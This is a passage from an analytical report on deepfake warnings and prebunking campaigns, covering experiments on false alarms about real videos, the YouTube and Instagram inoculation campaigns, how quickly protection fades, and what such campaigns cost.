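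Geissler and colleagues' tip about unlikely scenes can be applied whatever the quality of the image, but it is bad advice in wartime because it would have taught people to doubt a real photograph of a bombed maternity ward or a column of tanks in a suburb. A tip about glossy, film-like pictures has a similar problem, since professional photographers' real pictures of the fighting can look that way too.

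Forgers still make mistakes, such as the Russian phrases in the Shurma deepfake, and pointing one out is a good way to debunk a particular video. Teaching people to expect mistakes is riskier. Sweden published its last two household brochures six years apart, and a list of visual flaws in the first would have been badly out of date by the second.

### From a survey to a bombardment

Most participants in these experiments answered questions on a screen for a small payment. In the hit-and-run experiments, the warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, immediately before the only video. Spearing and colleagues note that people often overlook real warnings, which may therefore work less well. An official warning also has to keep working until the fake appears. Ukraine issued its warning two weeks before the fake, and the benefit of Geissler and colleagues' tips was no longer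 statistically detectable after the same interval.

Participants also had an advantage because being asked to sort videos into real and fake alerted them that some might be fake. A person sheltering in a cellar who receives a clip from a cousin has no such prompt, and may have a weak connection, a small screen and no time to watch it twice. Fear might make that person more credulous or more careful, but none of these experiments recreated that fear.

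In other ways, the laboratory probably makes warnings look less effective than they would be in practice. Participants had no opinion of John Carter before the experiment, but Ukrainians had watched Zelensky for years and could ask whether he would really say what he said in the deepfake. The viewers who doubted the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes probably did so partly because the speeches were so out of character. People whose lives depend on whether a video is real also have more reason to check than people earning a pound for a six-minute survey.

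Who gives the warning could matter as much as any of this. Clark and Lewandowsky's warning appeared to come from a social media platform, and they propose testing whether people would trust a warning more if it came from the police, a fact-checker or a government. A population that has rallied behind its leaders might accept an official warning much more readily than these participants did. But where people expect their government to lie, an official statement that a video is fake could persuade some of them that it is real.

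A more realistic test would be possible in peacetime. A civil defence agency could send its actual warning to a random half of a large panel. Weeks later, researchers could show both halves a feed that mixed real addresses by a well-known leader with a deepfake. They could then ask participants how they would respond, without first mentioning fakes. The researchers would have to reveal which video was fake immediately afterwards, and they could hardly use a surrender video in a country expecting an invasion.

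## When warnings make people doubt real videos

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that a general warning about deepfakes made Americans doubt real videos about as much as fake ones. Other researchers have improved people's judgement without making them more distrustful, so the harm may depend on how officials word a warning and what people then have to judge.

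### A general warning above a real video

For their first study, in 2020, the researchers filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They also made a deepfake of the speech, using face-swapping software trained on another recording of the actor. They randomly assigned 1,396 Americans to watch the real speech or the deepfake, with or without a warning above it. People who got the warning read that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which could make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning did not mention the video below it.

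At the end of the survey, participants rated how far they agreed that a computer had doctored or faked the video, on a 7-point scale from −3 to 3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake, from −0.4 to 0.1, and by 0.73 points for the real speech. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, so the warning may not have made people worse at telling the versions apart, but there was no sign that it made them better.

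The warning had little chance of helping people tell real from fake in this study, because both versions of the video showed the same unfamiliar man saying the same words. People who had read no warning could not tell the versions apart, and learning that deepfakes exist gave viewers no clue about which one they were watching. The more useful result is that the warning made people more suspicious of real footage.

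The second study used a real politician, Mitt Romney. In a 2002 debate for governor of Massachusetts, he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The position was unusual for a Republican, and few people knew he had held it, so a viewer might reasonably suspect a fake. The researchers showed the footage, with or without the same warning, to 1,925 people who knew Romney's party. For ethical reasons they did not make a deepfake of him, so this study could measure only false alarms.

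Belief that the Romney footage was fake rose by 0.26 points. The table shows how people in the two studies answered when asked whether the video was a deepfake. Ternovski and colleagues do not give the same breakdown in their main text for the actor's real speech.

| Video | Warning | Agreed it was fake | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the actor | No | 24.2% | 32.1% | 43.7% |
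| Deepfake of the actor | Yes | 35.4% | 38.9% | 25.7% |
| Real footage of Romney | No | 24.2% | 45.9% | 29.9% |
| Real footage of Romney | Yes | 34.6% | 40.6% | 24.8% |

The warning led another 11% of viewers to call the deepfake fake and another 10% to call the real Romney footage fake. The two videos differ too much to combine these figures into one measure of discernment, but the pattern resembles the results for the invented warning B, which only made people more suspicious. Even without a warning, almost a quarter of viewers agreed that the Romney footage was fake, perhaps partly because the question suggested it.

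The warning also reduced the share of people who accepted that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points. This drop was larger than the rise in the share who called the video fake, which suggests that some people disregarded the footage without deciding it was fake. When the researchers instead asked people to name any three facts about Romney, the share who described him as supporting abortion rights fell by only 3.1 points.

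The Romney footage resembles an important kind of real wartime message, in which a leader says something true but unexpected. A president who has promised to fight on may accept a ceasefire, or a mayor may order an evacuation a day after calling the town safe. People already have reason to doubt such a message because it seems out of character, and a general warning gives them another reason.

### How far the result applies

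Ternovski and colleagues caution against concluding that all information about deepfakes has this effect. They tested one alarmist message, modelled on warnings in the popular press, on an unrepresentative sample of people recruited online. The study also featured only one real politician, whom many Republicans had come to dislike by 2020.

The warning probably had a stronger effect because it appeared directly above the video. People tend to assume that a notice is there for a reason, so viewers may have taken it as a hint about that video. The general warning may therefore have worked partly like a false warning about that specific video. Someone who reads a government leaflet in March has less reason to connect it with a video that appears in May.

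The researchers did not measure how quickly the suspicion faded. They point out that people outside an experiment may see such warnings repeatedly, which could make the effect larger. In March 2021 they searched five popular American news sites and found 11,700 articles mentioning deepfakes, 62.5% of which contained words such as "threat", "danger" or "risk". A public service video in which the comedian Jordan Peele impersonated Barack Obama to warn Americans about deepfakes had over 8.4 million views on YouTube. A general government warning would add to these messages, and people who had already heard many of them might react less strongly to another.

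### Inoculation games and the 9% figure

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis of inoculation games and the larger analysis by Simchon and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about discernment and distrust. Their results on discernment conflict less than those conclusions suggest. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's measure of discernment is equivalent to how often a player rates a random true item as more trustworthy than a random false one, so guessing would give 50%. The figure rose by one to three percentage points in seven of the eight groups that played a game and stayed the same in the other. In the five control groups, changes ranged from a one-point fall to a two-point rise.

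Most of the gains were too small to be statistically significant, and some groups had fewer than 100 players. A small real benefit could easily go undetected in groups that small but show up once researchers combine many experiments. But the largest group, with 13,564 players, had no control group and rated only five news items. The researchers invented the three false items and took the two true ones from real events, so players may have learned to notice something about the invented items.

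The disagreement about distrust is harder to explain. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that players became significantly more inclined to answer "false" in seven of the eight groups, but the larger analysis found no such shift. Both analyses used experiments by proponents of inoculation, so the conflict is not simply between proponents' data and critics' data. The larger analysis covered many more experiments and included videos as well as games, but neither difference explains the conflicting results. Stafford, who discussed both analyses, moved back towards thinking that inoculation works but still wanted someone to resolve the contradiction between laboratories.

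Twomey and colleagues also support their concern about prebunking by writing that interventions against deepfakes improved people's ability to identify fakes but reduced their ability to identify real media by 9%. They cite *Seeing is Believing* (Tahir, Batool and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how people perceive deepfake videos.

*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) probably describes the same experiment. It had 94 participants, 25 deepfakes and only 4 real videos. Media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with a control group.

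If both figures come from this experiment, and the 9% means percentage points, the training must have improved the detection of deepfakes considerably. Let x be the gain on deepfakes. The gain over all 29 videos is then

(25x − 4 × 9) / 29 = 24

which gives an x of about 29 points. People would have gained 29 points on fakes and lost 9 on real videos, so their judgement would have improved overall. The 9% loss is also imprecise, because with four real videos it amounts to about one extra mistake for every three people.

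Training can be worthwhile in the laboratory but harmful on balance where fakes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 videos were fake, people with this training would catch about 3 more fakes and reject about 89 more real videos. But the experiment tested training in how to judge videos, not an official warning, so a government cannot use the 9% figure to estimate how much a warning like Ukraine's would reduce trust in real videos.

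### General alarm and specific denials

Perhaps the results conflict because general alarm does more damage than information about a particular falsehood. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested six kinds of message on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants read two posts on a mock Facebook page and then rated the accuracy of three true and two false claims on a four-point scale. The table compares the American results with those of a control group, in points on that scale.

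| Message | Fall in belief in false claims | Fall in belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing who made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Fact-check stressing the claim itself | 0.37 | Not significant |
| Tips on spotting fake news | 0.14 | Not significant |
| Tips on spotting biased news | Not significant | 0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| The same, saying misinformation is not widespread | 0.27 | 0.13 |

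The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims much more than belief in true ones, and they were the only messages that made people better at telling the two apart. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation, which comes closest to a general warning, reduced belief in true and false claims by nearly the same amount. In Poland, this coverage made people worse at telling true claims from false ones.

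The results do not fully support the researchers' summary that all the interventions reduced belief in false information but also harmed the credibility of true information. Tips on spotting fake news did not significantly lower belief in true claims in either the United States or Poland. None of the messages had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, both the benefits and the harm had disappeared.

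A calmer tone may reduce some side effects of warnings. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024), 1,790 Americans read an alarmist article about disinformation, a balanced one or neither. The alarmist article made people see disinformation as more dangerous and increased their support for heavy restrictions on online speech. The balanced article, which described both the existence and the limits of disinformation, made people see it as less dangerous and did not increase support for restrictions.

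Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not report whether either article made people doubt true news. Hoes and colleagues tested more reassuring news coverage and found that it lowered Americans' belief in true claims as much as ordinary coverage did. But the reassurance was vague and gave no figure for how common misinformation was. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also exclude countries at war, such as Ukraine, from their argument, because disinformation can pose a greater danger there. A wartime government could not honestly tell people that a fake was unlikely if it had evidence that one was coming.

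A specific warning casts doubt on fewer messages than a general one, but it can make people doubt those messages more strongly. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a specific warning that wrongly called John Carter's real confession a deepfake reduced the confession's influence more than a general warning did. An official who mistakenly labels a real video as fake may therefore reduce its influence more than a general warning would.

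This is a reason for a government that expects a fake surrender message to describe that message precisely and leave out general claims about deepfakes. Ukraine's 2022 warning included such a claim when it said that fakes could be almost indistinguishable from real videos.

Fact-checks and official denials tell people what is true as well as warning them, so their advantage over general warnings may come from the extra information rather than from being specific. To find out, researchers would need to compare a general warning with a specific one that gives no more evidence about the facts.

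### Written claims, videos and familiar speakers

The type of material may also matter. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed judgements of news headlines and tweets, and Hoes and colleagues tested written claims, while Ternovski and colleagues used video. Viewers who know the speaker may notice that something about a video is wrong, but readers of a written claim have no face or voice to examine.

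Groh and colleagues tested how well people could tell real speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump from fabricated ones. In their first experiment, 501 recruited participants knew that half the speeches were fabricated. They judged 57% correctly from a transcript, 64% from a silent video and 86% from a video with sound. When people could see and hear a president, they relied more on how he spoke than on what he said.

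In another experiment, 302 participants judged improved deepfakes without knowing how many there were. They correctly identified 86% of the real presidential speeches, 83% of the deepfakes voiced by an actor, and 72% of the deepfakes with a computer-generated voice.

These viewers could tell most real speeches from fakes, but people in the first study by Ternovski and colleagues could not distinguish the two versions of the unknown politician's speech. A warning can help viewers tell real videos from fakes only if they can find evidence when they look. If they find none, the warning can still make them more suspicious. This may partly explain why the warning raised suspicion by 0.73 points for the unknown politician's real speech but by only 0.26 for Romney's. The two studies also differed in other ways, including what the men said, so the comparison is only suggestive.

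If this explanation is right, general warnings become more harmful as deepfakes improve. Groh and colleagues used 2023 software for their improved fakes, and a synthetic voice alone made the fakes considerably harder to spot. Once forgers can copy a president as convincingly as Ternovski and colleagues copied their actor, telling viewers to look for evidence in the picture will mostly make them more suspicious. Viewers would then need information from outside the video, such as whether the president's office had published it.

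A general warning might also reduce trust in a little-known regional governor more than in a president whom people hear every evening, and the governor may be the one who has to order an evacuation.

### Why a suspicious sign is not proof

Teaching people to spot manipulation can also create distrust if they treat every sign of it as proof that a message is false. In five studies with 7,286 participants, inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at recognising it but not at telling true from false, according to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026). People got better at telling true from false only when the researchers added an accuracy prompt, a reminder to consider whether a claim is true.

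The result makes sense because true reports can be emotional too. A witness to a missile strike may be crying, and an honest official may sound frightened. Someone who has learned only that propagandists exploit fear could reject both. An accuracy prompt is meant to make that person also consider whether the strike happened.

Guo, Ye and colleagues tested a more detailed briefing in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (October 2026). They analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and sorted the methods of persuasion into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. Their full briefing taught people these methods and which ones tend to occur together, and reminded them that persuasive wording does not by itself make a claim false.

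The researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups. One received the full briefing, another only the lesson on persuasion, and a third only the reminder. The fourth received an accuracy prompt, and the fifth received no briefing. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how believable they found 7 true claims and 13 false ones written by AI.

Average belief in the true claims was almost the same in all five groups (5.08 to 5.09). The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but this gain was not statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and hardly changed for claims about familiar ones.

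This is encouraging for officials who must prepare people for events that have not happened yet. However, participants reported how familiar they were with each topic only after the briefing, so the briefing could have affected their answers. People who received a lesson on persuasion were also less likely to finish the study (85% did, compared with 92% in the other groups), and those who stayed may have been more motivated to learn.

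The evidence that trust survived is stronger than the evidence that judgement improved, but it rests more on the nearly identical averages than on the formal test. The test ruled out only changes in belief in true claims larger than 0.3 standard deviations. It could therefore have missed harm as large as the increase in suspicion of the Romney footage, which was about 0.2 standard deviations.

It is also unclear whether the reminder protected people's trust, because belief in true claims did not fall among people who had the lesson on persuasion without it. The clearest evidence for the reminder comes from a separate test in which a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated claims while simulating American adults. After the lesson alone, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its ratings of false claims did not fall. When the researchers added the reminder, its ratings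 of true claims rose and those of false claims fell. A language model's response to instructions is weak evidence of how frightened people would respond to a warning.

Other inoculation research also suggests that distrust is avoidable. In exploratory analyses for *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at judging false claims that supported delaying climate action, but did not measurably change how they judged true claims.

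People make the same mistake with visual signs of forgery. Ternovski and colleagues describe a case in Pennsylvania in which police accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping so that they would be removed from their squad. Forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. The officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye". Viewers also treated oddities as proof when they claimed that a recording flaw showed Putin was a deepfake, and when they made similar claims about real videos of Netanyahu.

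A government that teaches people about visual flaws could easily add a similar reminder, such as "Compression and poor lighting can make a real video look strange, so check where it came from before you call it fake." But Guo and colleagues tested their reminder on written claims, and nobody appears to have tested whether one like it protects trust in real videos.

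## Campaigns on YouTube and Instagram, and how long protection lasts

People who take part in experiments have agreed to read or watch the material, but a government would also have to reach people who have not. Since 2022, Google and its partners have tried to do this by running short prebunking videos as advertisements on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. These campaigns are the best evidence on how many people prebunking can reach and what it costs. They are less informative about deepfakes, because the videos taught viewers to recognise manipulation techniques such as scapegoating, not forged recordings of leaders.

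### An advertisement and one question

A prebunking campaign on a platform works much like any other advertising campaign. The sponsor makes a short video, chooses an audience by country, age or viewing habits, and pays the platform to show it. Advertisers on YouTube can also buy a brand lift survey, in which YouTube asks one question of some people who saw the advertisement and some who did not. In a prebunking campaign, the question is usually which manipulation technique an invented headline uses. The lift is the difference between the percentages of each group who answer correctly.

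*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for later campaigns. The researchers made five videos with Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies threats to open societies. In six online experiments with 6,464 Americans, the videos improved people's ability to recognise manipulation techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations.

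The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements in the United States, one about emotional language and the other about false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. In a test headline for the second video, the country had to either improve education or deal with street crime. Over 15 days, YouTube showed the videos to about 5.4 million adults who had recently watched political or news content. Viewers could skip them, and only 967,347 people, or 18%, watched for at least 30 seconds.

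Within 24 hours, YouTube offered a question to a random 30% of those who had watched that long. About 4% of them answered, which gave 11,432 responses to compare with 11,200 from people who had seen neither video. The share of correct answers was about five percentage points higher among viewers. The effect was 0.09 on Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two percentages. This was just below 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The video on false dichotomies had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05).

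Even this modest gain may be an overestimate, because the viewers had chosen to watch 30 seconds of a lesson on manipulation, while the control group included people who would have skipped it. Every test headline also used a manipulation technique, so the study cannot show whether the videos made people suspicious of honest headlines too.

### From refugees in Poland to the war in Ukraine

Jigsaw's next campaign was about Ukrainian refugees. It was due to start advertising in Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic at the end of August 2022, on YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, according to DW's *Google to combat misinfo on Ukrainian refugees* (2022). Jigsaw's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe* describes six videos, which the company made after consulting more than a dozen organisations in the region. The videos addressed two stories that had begun to circulate,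 one blaming the refugees for the rising cost of living and the other portraying them as violent.

In two weeks the videos reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks. Of all Google's campaigns, this one came closest to a specific warning, because it told people which stories to expect. Jigsaw reports that viewers became better at spotting the tactics but does not say by how much. It also gives no figures on whether the videos affected attitudes to refugees, which the false stories threatened to worsen.

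Google found the results promising enough to plan a campaign in Germany, as Klepper (2023) reported in *This is a good news story*. The partners avoided divisive subjects there, including the war. They taught viewers to recognize general manipulation techniques such as fearmongering, and did so again in Indonesia later in 2023.

In July 2024, the London-based company Moonshot ran a prebunking campaign in wartime Ukraine with Google and Jigsaw. Its report, *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine*, describes three videos in which Ukrainian influencers joked about manipulation in everyday settings such as a family kitchen. The videos covered emotional manipulation, taking information out of context, and astroturfing, which means faking a grassroots movement. One partner was the Center for Countering Disinformation, the state body that may have helped issue the 2022 warning about a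 fake surrender video.

The table compares the average lift in this campaign with the others for which a figure is available.

| Campaign | Audience | Gain in correct answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States (published 2022) | Adults who watched news or politics on YouTube | About 5 |
| Germany, 2023 | Ages 18 to 55 | 5.4 |
| Indonesia, 2023 | Ages 18 to 34, in Java | 1.8 |
| EU election, 2024 | Ages 45 and over | 1.5 |
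| Ukraine, 2024 | Ages 18 to 55, later also older people | 8.7 |

Moonshot credits the Ukrainian result to local influencers, humour and an appeal to national solidarity. This is a guess, because it did not compare the videos with versions without these features. Much of the gain came from the astroturfing video, with a lift of 17.8 points. Moonshot suggests the video gave Ukrainians a useful name for something they already knew. If so, the question partly tested vocabulary, since people who don't know what "astroturfing" means will struggle to pick it from a list, however well they recognise a fake protest movement.

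Still, the campaign shows that people in a country under bombardment will watch a lesson on manipulation and remember some of it, at least briefly. Moonshot estimates that 495,000 Ukrainians improved. It calculates such figures by multiplying the lift by the number of people reached, which implies that the campaign reached roughly 5.7 million people on YouTube.

### The 2024 EU election campaign

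The largest campaign ran from 15 May to 19 June 2024, around the European Parliament election. In three 50-second cartoons, a detective explained scapegoating, decontextualisation (taking information out of context) and discrediting (attacking a person's reputation). The campaign targeted people aged 45 and over, mainly in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Belgium. According to Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*, the videos reached over 120 million people on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for YouTube users alone.

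The number of different people reached may have been much smaller. Moonshot lists each video's reach separately for Germany, France, Italy and Poland, and these figures add up to 114 million. Anyone who saw all three videos counts three times in that sum. If the same people in each country saw all three, the campaign reached only about 38 million people in the four countries. The true number is between 38 million and 114 million, depending on how much the audiences overlapped.

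YouTube's one-question survey had 304,565 participants in those four countries and took place within 48 hours of viewing. The share of correct answers was on average 1.53 percentage points higher among people who had seen a video than among those who had not. The discrediting video had no effect in Germany or Poland, and the scapegoating video had none in Poland. Moonshot multiplies the gains by the number of people reached and concludes that at least 1.5 million viewers improved, but "at least" is unjustified because the total counts people again for each video that helped them.

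Biddlestone and colleagues tested the same videos in a separate survey of 19,735 people aged 45 and over in 12 EU countries, including several where the partners had bought no advertising. About three months after the election, participants watched either one of the cartoons or a compilation of the footballer Lionel Messi's career highlights, then judged a series of posts. Each manipulative post had a harmless counterpart on the same subject. Because participants watched the videos during the survey, it did not measure what people had retained from the campaign.

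The table shows the effects of the 50-second videos, in standard deviations.

| Video | Gap between ratings of manipulative and harmless posts | Naming the technique in manipulative posts | Saying that harmless posts used no technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating | +0.08 | +0.36 | −0.20 |
| Decontextualisation | +0.10 | +0.32 | −0.19 |
| Discrediting | +0.12 | +0.21 | −0.13 |

The first column of results is based on ratings of how manipulative each post seemed, from 1 to 7. The videos widened the gap between manipulative and harmless posts by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, but they did not make harmless posts seem more manipulative. When people had to choose a technique from a list, the videos helped them name the right one in manipulative posts, but also made them more likely to pick a technique for posts that used none.

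The researchers report larger improvements, of 0.20 to 0.38 standard deviations, in what they call technique discernment. They calculate this score by subtracting the percentage of harmless posts that people judged correctly from the percentage of manipulative posts they judged correctly. The measure is misleading because viewers who begin to mislabel harmless posts get a higher score.

Judging by the published standard deviations, the scapegoating video raised correct answers by about 13.7 percentage points for manipulative posts and lowered them by about 7.7 points for harmless ones. Subtracting the loss from the gain leaves a net improvement of 6.0 points, but the study's formula adds the two changes to give 21.4. If 10 of 1,000 posts were manipulative, viewers would correctly name the technique in one or two more of those 10 and mislabel about 76 more of the 990 harmless posts.

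Moonshot concludes that the videos did not make people distrust accurate information. The ratings support this conclusion, but the labels do not. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar wrong answers on the list may have confused people. Viewers might also have picked a technique because the question prompted them to, even if they did not think the post was manipulative.

The results also varied widely between countries. When the researchers analysed each country separately, the ratings improved in only five of the 12, though they could easily have missed small effects in Bulgaria, Ireland and Lithuania, where the samples were about 550 people each. On some measures, the videos helped educated people more, so a government that relied on such lessons might do least for the citizens who needed help most.

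Few participants remembered the original campaign. After each cartoon, the researchers asked people whether they had seen it, or another video from the same campaign, online in the previous three months. Only 406 of the 12,635 who answered, about 3%, said yes. Many of the others lived in countries where the campaign had no paid advertising, but more than half of the sample came from the five main target countries, where the videos had supposedly reached every YouTube user aged 45 and over.

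### Who answered the Instagram poll

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), a later study by van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, found a much larger gain. In February 2025 the researchers showed a 19-second video advertisement about emotional manipulation to 375,597 Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. The video included an invented headline linking yoga to "terrifying full body cancer". A poll then asked users about manipulation in another invented headline. Among those who had watched at least half of the video, 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% in a control group, a gain of 21 percentage points.

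The poll had two answers, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The control group did worse than that, which suggests that something about the question led people to the wrong answer. People who watched the video did about ten percentage points better than chance.

Only 12% of the users reached (45,285 people) watched at least half of the video, and the researchers invited no one else to join the treatment group. They collected 403 responses from this group, about one for every 930 people the advertisement had reached, and another 403 from the control group.

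Instagram does not let advertisers assign users to groups at random, so the researchers used birth months. People born in April, July or October went into the control group and did not get the video. The researchers left the 88% of viewers who stopped early out of the poll, so they compared people interested enough to keep watching with a control group that also included people who would have stopped. Polling everyone who was shown the video would have avoided this problem. If those who stopped early learned nothing, the average gain across everyone reached was at most about 2.6 points, close to the results on YouTube.

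Five months later the gain was 22 points. The researchers think the second poll probably reached different people from the same groups, so it does not show how much any one person remembered. They treat the stable gap as a sign of lasting protection, but it would also have remained stable if it existed before the campaign because the people who watched the video were already more attentive.

The click data strengthen this suspicion. People in the treatment group were about three times as likely as the control group to click a link to learn more, both just after the campaign and five months later. The researchers attribute this to the video, but people who watch advertisements about misinformation may be more likely to click on links about it anyway. Polling everyone offered the video, whether or not they watched it, would help settle the question.

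### Recognising a technique is not recognising a fake leader

None of these campaigns tested whether people could recognise an impersonation or would reject a false order. The deepfake of Zelensky from March 2022 told soldiers to go home, without blaming a minority or offering a false dichotomy. A viewer could therefore have learned to spot every technique in the campaign videos and still believed it.

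The lesson on decontextualisation comes closest to covering deepfakes, because Moonshot's definition includes AI-generated content shown without context. But one test item paired a photograph of a peaceful protest with a headline about violence. To judge it, people had to notice that the two did not match, whereas in a deepfake of a president, the picture, voice and message can all match.

All the campaign surveys also asked people directly, so they don't show whether people notice techniques unprompted, the question Wang and colleagues raised.

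A government could still use the same method with a different message. It could run a 20-second advertisement saying that the enemy may release a video of the president surrendering, that the video will be fake and that the country will fight on. It could then ask people in a one-question survey what they would do if they saw such an announcement, without showing them a forgery. The choice of speaker would matter, since people in the EU survey said they would trust industry experts and scientific organisations more than the government to deliver a prebunking campaign.

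### How protection fades

The YouTube surveys measured effects within a day or two. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed people for about a month. Their five experiments tested a text, a game and videos on a total of 11,759 Americans. Some participants received a booster, a second treatment eight or nine days after the first.

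The text was a version of the 2017 inoculation against the petition of dissenting climate scientists. Participants read the misleading petition either immediately after the text, about eight days later or about 29 days later, and then estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The game was Bad News, and players then rated how reliable misleading posts were. The 30-second video was about emotional language, and viewers rated manipulative and neutral posts. The video results below come from the last experiment, which also tested boosters.

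The table gives the difference between treated and untreated people in standard deviations.

| Treatment | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text's effect fell by about half in the first eight days and then faded more slowly. The game's effect seems to have faded faster, but almost half the players dropped out before the last test, leaving groups too small to detect a modest remaining benefit. The rows are not directly comparable because each treatment had a different test.

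The text's advantage may also come from what people had to remember. Its readers were told that 97% of climate scientists agree and were tested on that percentage, so they could do well by remembering a number. The video's viewers had to apply a lesson to posts they had never seen. A specific warning about a fake surrender is more like the text, since people need to remember only that their government will not surrender.

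According to the paper's abstract, the video's effect can last a month, but according to the discussion, it is no longer statistically significant within the first two weeks. The difference is probably due to testing. In the last experiment, everyone judged posts right after the first video and again a month later, and the researchers think that such a test can itself act as a booster. In the earlier video experiments, separate groups took the test at each point, so nobody had this practice, and most citizens who see a government warning will not have it either.

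Maertens and colleagues found no sign of the delayed growth in resistance that McGuire had suggested. In their data, protection was strongest at the start and faded fastest soon afterwards, much as people forget other things they have learned.

### Repeating the reason, not the alarm

Maertens and colleagues made two boosters to test whether a sense of threat or memory of the lesson makes protection last. The threat booster used emotional music and warned of online manipulation, but did not explain how the manipulation works. The memory booster repeated the explanation without the alarming content. A third group saw the original video again.

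After 29 days, the effect was 0.23 standard deviations for people who got no booster, 0.25 for those who saw the video again, 0.26 for those who got the threat booster and 0.44 for those who got the memory booster. The threat booster did not measurably increase people's motivation to resist manipulation or their memory of the lesson. The memory booster improved their memory but not their motivation. In all five experiments, people who remembered more also resisted better. That link alone would be weak evidence that memory helps people resist, since attentive people may do well on both, but the researchers assigned the boosters at random.

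Repeating the original video improved memory slightly more than the memory booster did, but added almost no protection. Something besides the amount people remembered must have made the memory booster work, perhaps its novelty. About 60% of participants also dropped out between the first and last tests. The memory booster's advantage needs to be replicated before a government builds a campaign around it.

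The result nonetheless suggests that a reminder should repeat the reason for disbelief, as in "The president will not surrender, so any video in which she does is false." A reminder such as "Beware of deepfakes" resembles the threat booster. Repeating that kind of alarm offers little benefit and, as the experiments on general warnings showed, may also make people doubt real videos.

### Two weeks or six years

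Ukraine's 2022 warning came two weeks before the fake. The text experiment had no test at 14 days, but its results suggest how much protection might have remained. A curve that fits them well is

d(t) = 0.74 × (t + 1)^−0.3

where d is the effect in standard deviations and t is the number of days since the treatment. It gives 0.38 after eight days and 0.27 after 29, close to the measured values. After 14 days it gives 0.33, or 44% of the original effect. If the effect instead shrank by a constant percentage each day between the eighth day and the 29th, 48% would remain. Either way, a little under half would survive for two weeks.

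The benefit of Geissler and colleagues' illustrated tips faded by a similar amount over two weeks, to 38% of its original size. The similarity is encouraging, but neither experiment tested a warning from a government at war. Ukrainians also had reminders that the participants lacked, because Zelensky kept appearing in new videos and refusing to surrender. Each appearance repeated the reason to reject a fake, so his ordinary broadcasts may have unintentionally worked as memory boosters.

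The calculation becomes useless over longer periods. Both curves fit the first month, but after a year the first leaves 17% of the original effect and the constant daily decline leaves less than 1%. Nobody can therefore use these data to predict what Swedes will remember from a booklet that arrived years ago. A household can keep a booklet and reread it, and people may remember one striking sentence longer than a lesson. But the longest of these experiments lasted a month, and Sweden published its last two editions six years apart.

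A government can deal with this uncertainty by using both methods. A booklet can introduce the rule in peacetime, when there is time to explain it. If an attack seems likely, officials can repeat the same sentence on television, on the radio and by text message. They should not wait for proof that a fake is coming, because after the video appears they would be denying it rather than warning people in advance.

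### Reach, cost and repetition

Advertising is cheap by the standards of national defence. Roozenbeek and colleagues paid about $0.05 for each view of at least 30 seconds, or $50,000 per million views. On Instagram, the price was $8.25 per thousand times the video appeared on a screen. At that rate, the 2025 campaign's 889,336 appearances would have cost about $7,300, or about $0.16 for each person who watched at least half of the 19-second video. Neither price includes making the video.

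The cost per person who learns something is higher than the cost per view. At $0.05 a view, a gain of five percentage points costs about $1 for each additional correct answer. With the EU campaign's 1.53-point gain, the cost would be about $3.30, and with the 8.7-point gain in Ukraine, about $0.60. These estimates use the American price for every country because Moonshot does not publish its costs. If half of the effect disappeared within two weeks, the costs would double for a fake that appeared then. No campaign has measured the cost of getting one more person to reject a deepfake.

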